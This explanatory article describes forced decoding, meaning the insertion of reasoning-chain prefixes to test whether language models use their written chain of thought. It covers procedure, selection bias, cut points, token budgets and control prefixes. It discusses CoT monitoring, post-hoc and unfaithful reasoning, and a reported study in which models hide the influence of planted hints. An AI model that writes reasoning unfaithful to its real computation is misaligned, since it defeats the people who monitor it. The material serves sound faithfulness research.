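# Forced decoding as a test of whether a language model uses its written reasoning

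## What forced decoding is and what question it asks

Forced decoding is a test of whether a language model uses the reasoning it writes down. Many language models write intermediate steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before they give an answer. In forced decoding, an experimenter inserts the first part of a chain, the prefix, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model generate from there. The written steps have some influence on the answer if different prefixes lead to different answers to the same question, and little if the answer stays the same whatever the prefix says.

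The question matters because people read reasoning chains to check how a model reached its answer, and some researchers want automatic monitors to read them for signs of misbehaviour. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) point out that such a monitor is informative only if the chain shapes the output. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran experiments that cut chains short and inserted mistakes into them. They observed that a chain can come before the answer without causing it. The chain may be post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after the answer is settled.

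### Why a fixed prefix is an intervention

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The computation doesn't depend on where the earlier tokens came from, so an experimenter can supply the first fifty tokens of a chain of thought, and the model will compute probabilities for the fifty-first as if it had written them itself.

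In ordinary runs, the chain and the answer vary together for many reasons. For example, a hard question may produce both a muddled chain and a wrong answer without the muddle causing the error. In forced runs, the experimenter keeps the question the same and sets the first steps of the chain. If the answers differ after two prefixes, the difference comes from either the prefixes or random sampling, and repeated runs average out the randomness.

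The same point has a compact form in probabilities. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the probability of an answer into two parts, the writing of a chain and the answering from it. For chains made of discrete text this amounts to

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain),

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Forcing a prefix takes the first steps out of the model's hands and leaves a sum over the possible endings only:

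P(answer | question, prefix) = Σ P(ending | question, prefix) × P(answer | question, prefix, ending).

Both lines use the model's own rule for continuing a prefix. Forcing changes which prefixes occur, so an experimenter can study one that the model might write only once in a million runs. The question appears in every term of the second line.

Some engineers use this property to control models rather than measure them. In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) built software that edits a model's written reasoning as the model produces it, so that generation continues from the edited text. On a clinical benchmark about sudden hearing loss, the edits raised the share of protocol-compliant outcomes for the target condition from 25.1% to 83.5%. The editing rules could insert required wording directly, so the increase is good evidence that edited text can steer a model but weaker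 evidence about how a model treats reasoning it wrote unaided.

### The procedure

A forced-decoding test could use this problem: "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and loses 15 pens. How many are left?" A correct chain of reasoning has two steps, 12 × 8 = 96 and then 96 − 15 = 81.

1. Obtain a chain. Run the model on the question and save everything it writes before the answer. The chain can also come from elsewhere: *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) starts from reference solutions, and *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives one model's chain to another.
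2. Cut the chain at the end of a step. Here the experimenter keeps "12 × 8 = 96" and discards the rest. A cut after the last step would leave 81 in the prefix, and the model could simply copy it.
3. Place the prefix in the model's own turn, after the question, and leave the turn open.
4. Generate. Either let the model go on reasoning until it answers by itself, which is a free continuation, or add a cue such as "The answer is" and take whatever comes next, which is a forced answer.
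5. Score the answer, repeat the run, and compare the success rate with that of runs that started differently. *Reasoning that Travels*, for instance, decodes five times from each prefix.

For the pens, the finished text has these parts:

| Part | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 lost; how many are left? | The experimenter |
| Prefix | 12 × 8 = 96 | An earlier run, now fixed |
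| Continuation | 96 − 15 = 81, so 81 pens are left | The model, generating freely |

Step 3 needs care with chat models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that a conversation reaches the model as one token sequence, with special markers showing where each message starts and stops. By default, the software closes a finished message and opens a new one. To continue a message, which the documentation calls "prefilling", the experimenter has to switch on an option that removes the closing marker. Many reasoning models also keep the chain in a separate field from the visible reply. Putting the prefix in the reasoning field keeps the reasoning block open. If the prefix goes in the reply field, the template closes that block before generation begins. The step "12 × 8 = 96" would then appear at the start of the reply, and the run would no longer test the reasoning chain.

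Some experiments place the chain in the model's turn and then ask for the answer in a new user turn. Lanham and colleagues did this when they cut chains short. Jia and Mu object that a new turn can lead the model to work the problem out again from the question, so they continue within the same turn. This choice is sound because it is closer to what the model does in ordinary use. But their claim that the method does not allow the model to re-derive the answer from the question is too strong. In most of their own runs on grade-school mathematics, the model reached the right answer even though they had altered a step.

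### Two routes from question to answer

That result is possible because the prefix never replaces the question. The model can reach an answer by either of two routes, or by a mixture of them:

```
question ───► reasoning chain ───► answer
    │                                ▲
    └────────────────────────────────┘
```

Forced decoding intervenes on the written reasoning, through which the question can affect the answer. The question can also still affect the answer directly, because it remains in the text and the model can use it when generating every later token.

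In the pens example, a model that subtracts 15 from the written 96 gets 81, and so does a model that ignores the prefix and computes 12 × 8 − 15 itself. A correct answer after a correct prefix therefore doesn't show whether the model used the prefix. To distinguish the two cases, we need to compare how often the model answers correctly with this prefix and how often it does so with no chain or a different one.

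The lower route can be strong or weak depending on the task. Lanham and colleagues tested one 175-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions with and without a chain. It scored 96% both ways on easy school science questions, but on algebra word problems it scored 28% without a chain and 43% with one. On the science questions, the model would answer correctly nearly every time after a correct prefix, so an experimenter would learn very little from those answers about whether it had used the prefix.

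### Causal use and faithfulness

People often use the same term for two claims about a reasoning chain, though either can be true without the other. The first, causal use, is that the answer depends on the chain's content, so changing the chain changes the answer. The second, faithfulness, is that the chain accurately represents the process that produced the answer.

Suppose that a note beside the pen question gives the answer as 81. The model works backwards from the note, 81 + 15 = 96, writes "12 × 8 = 96" as its first step, and then subtracts 15 from the written 96. If the 96 is replaced with 98, the answer changes to 83. The written reasoning therefore has a causal effect on the answer, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't show that the 96 came from the note. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment on three models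 whose answers contained a certain expected element in over 99% of ordinary runs. Hints placed in the reasoning section pushed that rate below 15% for the Qwen models, a Chinese open-weight family. The paper also reports that the models do not disclose the hints' influence.

Now suppose the model internally multiplies 12 by 8 and then subtracts 15 while it processes the question. Afterward, it writes out the same two steps. If we replace the written 96 with 98, the answer is still 81, because the model had computed it before writing the first step. The chain is faithful because it describes the computation correctly, but the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues allow for this case when they say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

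Forced decoding directly tests only causal use. Jia and Mu likewise claim to measure the link from chain to answer, and they leave the link from internal computation to chain to researchers who trace circuits inside the model. The measurement is still relevant to faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues argue that reasoning that is not post-hoc has fewer ways to be unfaithful, and they present each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that a chain is faithful.

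### What re-reading the prefix restores

A model does not start from a blank state when it is given a prefix, and this affects what a successful run can show.

A language model computes a set of internal states for each token, layer by layer. Later tokens draw on those states through the attention mechanism, which looks up numbers called keys and values for every earlier position. Software usually stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model need not recompute them for each new token (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026, *The Illusion of Equivalence*).

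When an experimenter pastes "12 × 8 = 96" into a new run, the model doesn't have the old cache, so it processes the question and the prefix again to rebuild its states. The states at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the same tokens produce the same states, apart from rounding. Suppose that in the original run the model had already worked out 81 internally by the time it wrote 96. Forcing the same text recreates that hidden result too, so a right answer afterwards doesn't show whether the continuation used the text or the hidden computation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) makes the corresponding point that, when forced to answer, the model can use the activations of all layers at the earlier tokens.

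If another model wrote the prefix, the rebuilt states are those of the model reading it. Anything the first model computed but didn't write down is lost, unless the second model computes it too.

Rounding can change the text a model generates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Processing a whole prefix at once uses a different order from writing it token by token. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (Lorup, 2026) tested the effect on 200 difficult science questions, using a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. Lorup ran each continuation once from the original cache and once from a cache rebuilt from identical tokens. At the common 16-bit precision, 166 of the 200 continuations differed. Twenty answers changed between right and wrong, but the changes largely cancelled, and overall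 accuracy differed by one percentage point. At 32-bit precision, with the prefixes held fixed, Lorup found no difference in the generated text. When Lorup swapped the caches between diverging runs, every continuation followed the cache it received, which shows that the difference was in the stored states.

Chodavarapu and Xu's results are less reassuring. In their 16-bit runs, the text always diverged, and accuracy was higher with the cache in 8 of 9 conditions. But their comparison runs recomputed the entire text at every new token, while a forced run rebuilds the prefix once and then generates normally. Lorup's design is closer to forced decoding, and its lesson is that success rates over many questions are more trustworthy than any single replay. An experimenter should also rebuild the prefix the same way in every condition, because comparing a forced run with the saved original mixes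 the effect of the prefix with the effect of rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds batch size and the number and type of GPUs to the settings worth holding constant, since small early differences can grow into quite different reasoning chains.

### Where the name comes from

The term "forced decoding" is older than reasoning chains. In speech recognition and machine translation, decoding is the search for the best output given an input, and forced decoding fixes the output in advance. The speech-recognition tutorial *4.4.1 Forced Alignment* describes a recogniser that receives the exact transcript and only has to line it up with the sound. *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (2023) uses the term for a similar operation that produces a confidence score for how well a recording matches the target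 words.

In *Training Phrase Translation Models with Leaving-One-Out*, Wuebker, Mauser and Ney (2010) made a translation system reproduce known translations to learn which phrases corresponded to which, a method they called forced alignment. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation through Phrase-based Forced Decoding*, Zhang, Utiyama and colleagues (2017) credited that line of work and used the idea to score finished translations. Their basic version discards every partial translation that departs from the given one.

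These older methods usually fix the whole output and measure how well it fits the input, whereas a reasoning test fixes only the beginning and examines what the model generates next. The closest earlier method is interactive translation, in which a person approves the start of a sentence and the system completes it. *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search* (2017) traces that work back to 2002. *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents* (2019) describes a neural version in which the search follows a single path through the approved words and branches only after them.

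Papers on reasoning chains use different names for forced decoding. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) uses two of its own, depending on whose chain supplies the prefix, and *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) contrasts free continuation with forced extraction of an answer. The procedures named below all use a fixed prefix but differ in what follows it.

| Name | Where it appears | What the experimenter does |
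|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Hugging Face | Writes the start of the model's message; a general technique, with uses outside reasoning tests |
| Forced continuation | Jia and Mu | Lets the model go on in the same turn, in their case after an altered step |
| Prefix-completion | *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* | Supplies a chain without its final derivation and has the model fill in the answer |
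| Prefix-conditioned evaluation | *Reasoning that Travels* | Supplies growing prefixes, followed by a forced answer or a free continuation |
| Forced answering, early answering | *Reasoning Theater* | Cuts the chain and asks for the answer at once |
| Forced extraction | *The Detection-Extraction Gap* | Adds words after the prefix that call for an immediate answer |
| Prefix-branch probe | *The Last Word Often Wins* | Stops the model's own chain after each step and asks for the answer |
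| Reference-chain protocol | *The Last Word Often Wins* | Asks for the answer after growing prefixes of a chain known to be correct |

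## Choosing the prefix and reading the answer

### The model and the problems

The test requires a model whose reasoning the experimenter can write into. This is always possible with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever runs the model controls the whole token sequence. Some commercial services hide the reasoning or accept only finished messages, which rules the test out. A possible substitute is a model that reasons in its visible reply. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used such a model to study addition, because the version with a separate reasoning section produced unmanageably long outputs as the numbers grew. Dalton leaves open whether the two kinds of reasoning play the same causal role, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

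The problems should be ones that the model sometimes gets wrong, because a prefix can't improve a near-perfect score much. If the model scores 0% without a prefix, it has no successful runs to take one from, and a failure after a prefix from another source may only mean that the remaining steps are too hard. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) averaged its main measurements only over problems with at least one right and one wrong run. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) dropped every chain whose question the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, along with chains that raised the model's confidence in the answer by less than half. Filters like these make an effect easier to see, but the results then apply only to the cases that were kept. In the second paper, those are chains that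 helped, which may be a minority on easy tasks.

The experimenter should use separate runs to select the problems and to measure the baseline. Suppose the model solves each of 500 problems half the time, and the experimenter keeps those it fails in all four trial runs. About 31 problems will pass this filter by chance. About half of the later runs on them will succeed even if the prefix has no effect. If the trial runs also serve as the baseline, the prefix will seem to have raised the success rate from 0% to 50%.

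### The source of the prefix

A prefix from the model's own run is closest to ordinary use. A reference solution is more likely to be correct, but it may be written in a style the model would never produce, and such off-policy text can change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content.

Dalton's addition study took three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter model, saved after successive stages of training, and gave each version the chains that the others had written. Versions that read the same chains reached similar accuracy, and chains from the final version raised the accuracy of all three. Accuracy therefore depended more on which version wrote the chain than on which version read it. But the readers received whole chains and had only to give the final answer, so they may have done little more than copy digits. This makes the comparison weak evidence about how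 a model uses a partial chain, though it is still good evidence about which version writes better chains.

Wherever the prefix comes from, its steps need to be checked. In the pen problem from the previous section (12 boxes of 8 pens, 15 lost), a run might write "12 × 8 = 98" and then "98 − 15 = 81". The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right, and a program that checks only final answers would label the first step a correct prefix. A calculator can check arithmetic, but checking other kinds of reasoning takes a person or a second model.

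### Why prefixes from successful runs mislead

The easiest way to collect good prefixes is to keep the runs that ended in the right answer and truncate them. This inflates the results even if the prefixes help no more than what the model would ordinarily have written.

Suppose that half of a model's runs on a problem begin with a good idea and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half begin badly and succeed 30% of the time. The no-prefix baseline is 60%. Out of 100 runs, 45 successes come from good beginnings and 15 from bad ones, so three-quarters of the successful runs began well. If the experimenter takes prefixes only from those 60 successful runs and continues from each, the expected success rate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. This is 15 points above the baseline because choosing only successful runs excluded most of the bad beginnings.

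In general, let *s* be the chance of success from a given prefix. Then

success after prefixes of successful runs = average of *s* + (variance of *s*) ÷ (average of *s*).

The second term is zero only if every prefix is equally promising.

The inflation disappears when prefixes are not selected. The no-prefix success rate is the average of *s* over all the prefixes the model might write, weighted by how often it writes them. An experimenter who cuts a random sample of the model's own runs and continues them under the same rules should therefore get the no-prefix rate, apart from sampling error. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove the more general result that, for a fixed way of continuing, the expected change in the chance of final success is zero at every step of a chain, although the chance can rise or fall in individual runs. If unselected prefixes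 from the model's own runs produce a clear gain on average, the experimenter should look for a difference in selection, token budget or scoring.

Selection can have a large effect, as Iwase and colleagues' data show. They cut each run after 75% of its tokens and generated a new ending. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded in about 34% of ordinary runs on a set of olympiad-level science problems. When the original run had ended in the right answer, the new ending reached it again 66% of the time. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of problems, because the second leaves out those with only right or only wrong runs. Still, an experimenter who saw only these numbers could easily credit the prefix text with a 32-point gain, when much of that gain comes from picking runs that were going well.

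Iwase and colleagues put the same effect to practical use. Runs that had ended in a wrong answer reproduced that answer only 22% of the time on the science problems, and right answers recurred more often than wrong ones for all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. They call this reproducibility "prefix consistency". They let a model answer a question many times and give more weight to answers that recur on regeneration. This weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Prefix consistency is a good signal of which answers to trust, but it doesn't measure causal use, since a model that ignored its prefix and always solved the problem afresh would also reproduce answers to easy questions.

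Selecting prefixes by how their chains ended can also hide failures. Zhou and colleagues studied how often a small reasoning model loses a correct answer by continuing to reason. They paused each chain every 512 tokens, asked for an answer, and cut the chain at the first correct one, regardless of how the chain later ended, which gave 379 prefixes. New continuations kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time for the 12 prefixes whose original chains had ended wrong, compared with 98.0% for the rest. Selecting only chains that ended correctly would have excluded those 12 prefixes.

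An experimenter may still choose prefixes because their steps are correct, but it is a mistake to choose them by their final answer. Choosing by correct steps makes the content of those steps the subject of the test, and matched control prefixes can show how much that content contributes.

### Where to cut

A single cut gives one point on a curve, so most experiments use several. Some cut after every sentence, others every few hundred tokens or at fixed percentages of the chain.

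Cutting chains at fixed percentages keeps every chain in the comparison, but it mixes prefixes of very different lengths. A 10% prefix is 70 tokens of a 700-token chain and 290 tokens of a 2,900-token one. Cutting at fixed token counts avoids this, but short chains end before the later cuts. The chains that remain tend to belong to harder problems, so average accuracy can fall at later cuts even if longer prefixes don't lower accuracy on any individual chain.

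Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Over the same range, the chains still running improved by 8.5 points over their own earlier accuracy, but easy problems left the group as their chains finished, which lowered the average by 16.8 points. They found the same pattern in every other setting where accuracy among unfinished chains fell. An accuracy curve over token counts should therefore follow a fixed group of chains.

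Closer spacing also finds more events. When the same authors checked 240 chains every 1,024 or 512 tokens, they found five that had held a right answer early but ended wrong. When they checked every 256 tokens, they found seven. Such counts are comparable only between experiments with the same spacing.

### How many runs, and how many tokens

A single forced run shows one of many possible endings. If the true success rate from a prefix is 50%, the observed rate in eight runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 18 percentage points. With 100 runs, it is 5 points. Eight runs are enough to distinguish a prefix that almost never succeeds from one that almost always does, but not to rank two that both succeed fairly often.

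When estimating an average over many problems, adding problems usually helps more than adding runs on each one. Zhou and colleagues drew only four continuations from each of their 379 prefixes and estimated the average loss from continuing at 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2. Runs on the same problem resemble each other, so the interval has to treat each problem, not each run, as the independent unit. In a larger sample from the same study, ten of 367 problems produced 40% of the chains that lost an early right answer. Treating every chain as independent would have made the estimate look more precise than it was.

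If the token budget, the maximum length of a run, is too small, it can produce a false result. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommended walking. Jo first allowed 1,024 tokens per run. With reasoning switched on, the rate of wrong recommendations ranged from 45% to 95% across five versions of the instructions, which suggested that reasoning reduced the error.

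Jo then read the 35 reasoning runs that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had hit the limit mid-reasoning. These truncated runs had counted as not recommending walking. When Jo repeated the reasoning runs with 4,096 tokens, none stopped early, the share of wrong recommendations rose to between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Jo used no prefixes, but forced decoding is at least as prone to this error. If the limit covers the whole chain, a long prefix leaves fewer tokens for the continuation. If it covers only new text, runs with a prefix are allowed a longer total chain than runs without one. It is safest to set a limit high enough that few runs reach it and to report the share of truncated runs for every condition. That limit can be very high. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 44% of chains hit a limit of 4,096 tokens and 11% still hit one of 16,384.

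### Asking for the answer at once

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues established the basic design for forced answers, which they called "early answering". They sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains averaged four sentences. They cut each chain after every sentence, beginning with an empty chain, and asked for the single most likely answer. They read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the options. Then they counted how often this choice matched the model's choice after the complete chain, whether or not that final choice was correct.

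The result is a curve of agreement against the share of the chain the model had seen. The curve stays at 100% if the answer is settled from the start, and starts low and climbs if later sentences change the answer. The area over the curve summarises it in one number, which is zero when no cut changes the answer. It was 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 for ARC Easy, the grade-school science questions. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three lowest-scoring tasks.

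Reasoning can get a high score by changing the model's answers, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although the chain raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The chains often changed the model's answer, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The figures come from one 2023 model that wrote a few sentences per question, so they are a poor guide to current models, which may write thousands of tokens.

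Reasoning models need an extra step before the cue. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first inserts the marker that ends the reasoning section, then the opening words of an answer. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) adds an instruction that begins "Stop reasoning now" and allows at most 64 further tokens. That limit blocks long deliberation but leaves room for a short calculation such as "96 − 15 = 81". Experimenters should read a sample of forced answers and set aside those in which the model resumed calculating, because they are in effect short free continuations.

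### When the answer stops changing

By forcing an answer after every sentence, an experimenter can look for the point where the model settles on an answer, often called the commitment point. Recent papers define this point differently, and the definition affects the result.

Parekh and Goyal use the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. This is simple, but it counts lucky guesses. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include a right one 94% of the time. Successive forced answers are not independent, so the real error is smaller, but it always makes the model seem to commit earlier than it did. Parekh and Goyal say that their measure concerns timing and leaves open whether the visible steps caused the answer.

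Datta and colleagues look instead for the last change of answer. They found that forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, around three times per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions for some models. They therefore also report smoothed results, which count a new answer only after it lasts for several sentences. Their headline results for Qwen3-4B are that the answer changes in only 32% of queries and that an average of 760 tokens follow the last change. The 760-token figure matches the smoothed data; the unsmoothed averages come to about 550 tokens.

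The 32% also depends heavily on the mix of tasks. After smoothing, the answer changed at some point in 77% of the numerical problems but in only about 1% of the questions that asked the model to select a software tool, where its direct answer was nearly always its final one. The numerical problems give little support to the claim in the paper's title that models decide early, if "early" means before they reason. Datta and colleagues report that on three harder benchmarks, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change in the answer.

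Scalena and colleagues track confidence, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer, and place the boundary at the sentence that raises it most. Some sentence will always have the largest rise, even in a chain where confidence grows steadily, so the definition alone doesn't show that models settle suddenly. But in about 3,100 chains from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which supports the claim for that model. The boundary's position varied mainly with the model family. It came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Google's Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B.

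All three methods measure the answer the model gives when someone stops it, which can differ from the answer it would reach if allowed to continue. Zhou and colleagues tested this difference at 90 points where the model already had a right answer. At each point, they inserted a sentence that claimed an earlier error and stated a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards. When it continued freely from the same text, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The inserted sentence had a large effect on the forced answers but hardly any on the final ones, because the model usually recovered.

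### Letting the model continue

In April 2026, Wang and Zhu compared free continuations with forced answers in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*. They cut chains at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and scored each prefix in two ways:

continuation score = (continuations that end in the correct answer) ÷ (continuations generated), with eight per prefix;

forced score = 1 if the forced answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

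Averaged over problems, the two scores differed enormously at early cuts. For GPT-OSS-120B with a 10% prefix, continuations were right 92% of the time and forced answers 22%. The difference, in percentage points, shrank as the prefix grew:

| Prefix length | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 54 | 41 |
| 20% | 55 | 44 | 30 |
| 30% | 38 | 29 | 18 |
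| 50% | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 70% | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The wording of the cue accounts for part of the gap. Wang and Zhu tried five cues on 100 problems. With a 10% prefix, forced accuracy ranged from 5% to 41% for Qwen3-32B and from 0% to 26% for GPT-OSS-120B. Even the best cue left a gap of 39 points. Zhou and colleagues found the wording less important. When a shortened chain led to an answer both with and without a cue, the two answers were both right or both wrong 85.7% of the time. But 69% of their shortened chains led to no answer without a cue, so the comparison covers only chains after which the model was ready to answer. The cue probably matters most when the reasoning is far from finished.

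The errors fit this explanation. Of the failures that Wang and Zhu classified, 59% were outputs of one or two characters and 30% were intermediate results. In the pen problem, a model stopped after "12 × 8 = 96" might give 96, having used the right method but not yet done the subtraction.

The paper's summary says that free continuations recover the correct answer even at 10% of the chain, and that forced answers fail "on 42% of these cases". The 42% is best read as a share of all the problems, for one model at one cut, although the wording suggests a share of the recoverable cases. An appendix lists 208 such failures for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, and 208 is 42% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The failure rate among recoverable problems must be higher. For GPT-OSS-120B, if both averages cover the same problems, the forced answer failed for at least 70 of every 92 successful continuations,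 or 76%.

### Whether the early prefix helped

Wang and Zhu conclude that the answer can be recovered from the model's state at an early cut, but that forcing fails to extract it. On this basis, they estimate that 52% to 88% of reasoning tokens come after the answer is available. But a continuation from a 10% prefix is a nearly complete attempt at the problem. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, such continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, which is enough to solve most of these problems from the beginning, so a high success rate may show only that the model is good at these problems.

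A no-prefix baseline tests this, and Wang and Zhu report one in an appendix. On the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, fresh runs without a prefix scored 87.6%, and continuations from the 10% prefix scored 89.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the 10% prefix added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model. So nearly all of the success with the 10% prefix is the model's ordinary success rate. Wang and Zhu accept that the early prefix adds little accuracy on the mathematics problems, but take this as a sign that the model had already computed the answer. The figures give no reason to prefer that explanation to the simpler one that the model worked out the answer after the prefix.

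Two of their other results also support the simpler explanation. In a test on 50 problems, continuations from a 2% prefix were right about 90% of the time, though the prefix was only roughly 60 tokens, hardly enough to restate the question. When they replaced the last 30% of a 10% prefix with random tokens, success fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They infer that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but a model that barely needed the prefix would produce the same results.

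The baseline is imperfect. It is a majority vote over eight fresh runs, whereas the prefix score averages single continuations. Voting normally raises accuracy, so a fair baseline of single runs might well be lower, and the prefix might help more than the comparison suggests. In another comparison on MATH-500, however, the vote scored 71.8% for Qwen3-32B, while a single complete run scored 82.0%. Voting rarely lowers accuracy by that much, so the fresh runs may have had too few tokens or been scored differently.

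The later cuts show a similar irregularity. Qwen3-32B's continuation score on MATH-500 fell from 81.0% at the halfway point to 67.5% at the 90% cut. The token budget is a likely cause. Wang and Zhu limited each continuation to twice the length that remained in the original chain, so a run that resumed at 90% of a 3,000-token chain could write only 600 tokens. Some runs probably reached the limit before reaching an answer. Wang and Zhu suggest that later text disturbs an answer the model had already reached, but this is less likely because the original chains went on from the 90% point to the model's usual accuracy of about 82%.

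Each readout in a prefix test needs its own comparison. Free continuations should be compared with complete runs without a prefix, and forced answers with direct answers. The gap between a free continuation and a forced answer mostly measures how much the remaining reasoning contributes.

### What eight continuations can establish

Wang and Zhu also use continuations to decide when a model may stop reasoning early. In one version of their rule, the model stops if at least six of eight continuations agree. They guarantee that if six of eight are correct, the true success rate from that prefix is at least 50%, with at least 91% probability.

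The guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average can stray from the true one. For *N* runs and an error of ε, their version gives a probability of at least

1 − 2 exp(−2*N*ε²).

With *N* = 8 and ε = 0.25, the exponent is −2 × 8 × 0.0625 = −1, so the guaranteed probability is 1 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.26, or 26%, not 91%. Only errors in one direction matter here, so the factor of 2 can be dropped, but that raises the figure only to 63%.

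Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small samples, but the binomial distribution gives the exact value. If the true success rate is 50%, eight continuations have 256 equally likely outcomes. Six are correct in 28 of them, seven in 8 and all eight in 1. The chance of six or more correct continuations is therefore 37 ÷ 256, or 14.5%, and it is lower for weaker prefixes. So the rule rejects a prefix with a success rate of 50% or less at least 85.5% of the time, which is well above the minimum given by Hoeffding's bound but below 91%. The chance that a prefix that passes is a good one also depends on how many weak prefixes were in the pool.

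Repeated testing weakens the rule further. Wang and Zhu check up to nine cuts per chain and stop at the first that passes. If the true success rate were 50% at every cut, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.855⁹, or about 75%. Requiring seven correct continuations lowers this to 27%, and requiring all eight lowers it to about 3.5%. When Wang and Zhu calibrated the threshold on half of the MATH-500 problems, the result was a requirement of all eight for four of the five model configurations.

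## Comparisons that show whether the prefix did the work

A model that answers 81 after the correct prefix "12 × 8 = 96" in the pen problem may have used the written 96 or solved the problem again from the question. The prefix may also have helped without the model using the 96, because every extra token gives the model another round of computation and text that looks like careful reasoning may prompt a more careful answer. The answer is 81 in each case, so an experimenter has to run the same problems under other conditions and compare the success rates to tell these explanations apart.

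### A comparison for each explanation

A baseline measures how well the model does without the prefix. The experimenter compares free continuations with a no-prefix baseline, and forced answers with direct answers. To get a direct answer from a reasoning model, the experimenter opens the reasoning section and closes it with nothing inside. If the model does just as well without the prefix, solving the problem afresh is enough to explain its success. If it does clearly better with the prefix, something about the prefix helped.

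The baselines don't show what about the prefix made the difference, because they differ from the prefix run in length as well as content. To separate the two, three control prefixes each have exactly as many tokens as the correct prefix but keep a different part of it.

| Control prefix | What it keeps | What it loses | If it helps as much as the correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: tokens drawn from the model's vocabulary | Length | All meaning | Extra computation explains the gain |
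| Swapped: the start of a chain for another question | Length and the look of reasoning | Any link to this question | The style of the text explains the gain |
| Shuffled: the same tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary | Order, and so the argument | Single words or numbers explain the gain |

The shuffled control matters most when a prefix contains useful numbers. A jumbled "= 8 96 12 ×" still shows the model a 96, and a model that only needs to see that number could do well with it. The swapped control is stricter when the swapped chains come from similar problems. A chain about the French Revolution shares very little with the pen problem, but one about crates of apples also multiplies and then subtracts, so comparing against it also rules out the possibility that the prefix only reminded the model of the general method.

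These controls can push the model's score below the baseline. Random tokens form a kind of text that the model hardly ever saw in training, and a swapped chain can lead it towards the answer to the wrong question. When a control lowers the score, the gap between the correct prefix and the control includes that harm, so it overstates how much the correct prefix helped. Experimenters should therefore compare every condition with the baseline as well as with the correct prefix.

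The expected score with a swapped prefix also depends on the readout. In a free continuation, the model can detect that the prefix is about a different problem and start again, so its score should end up near the no-prefix baseline. A model forced to answer immediately can't start again.

### An invented example with 200 problems

The numbers in this example are invented. A model attempts 200 problems once under each of four conditions. It always continues freely, with the same generous token limit. The correct prefixes contain the first half of a checked solution.

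| Condition | Right answers | Success rate | Difference from no prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 120 | 60% | |
| Correct half prefix | 170 | 85% | +25 points |
| Swapped prefix | 116 | 58% | −2 points |
| Shuffled prefix | 126 | 63% | +3 points |

Every condition uses the same problems, so the experimenter can compare results problem by problem. The model solved 114 problems both with and without the correct prefix, and failed 24 in both conditions. It solved 56 only with the prefix and 6 only without it. Only these 62 problems help show whether the prefix made a difference. If it had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall in either group.

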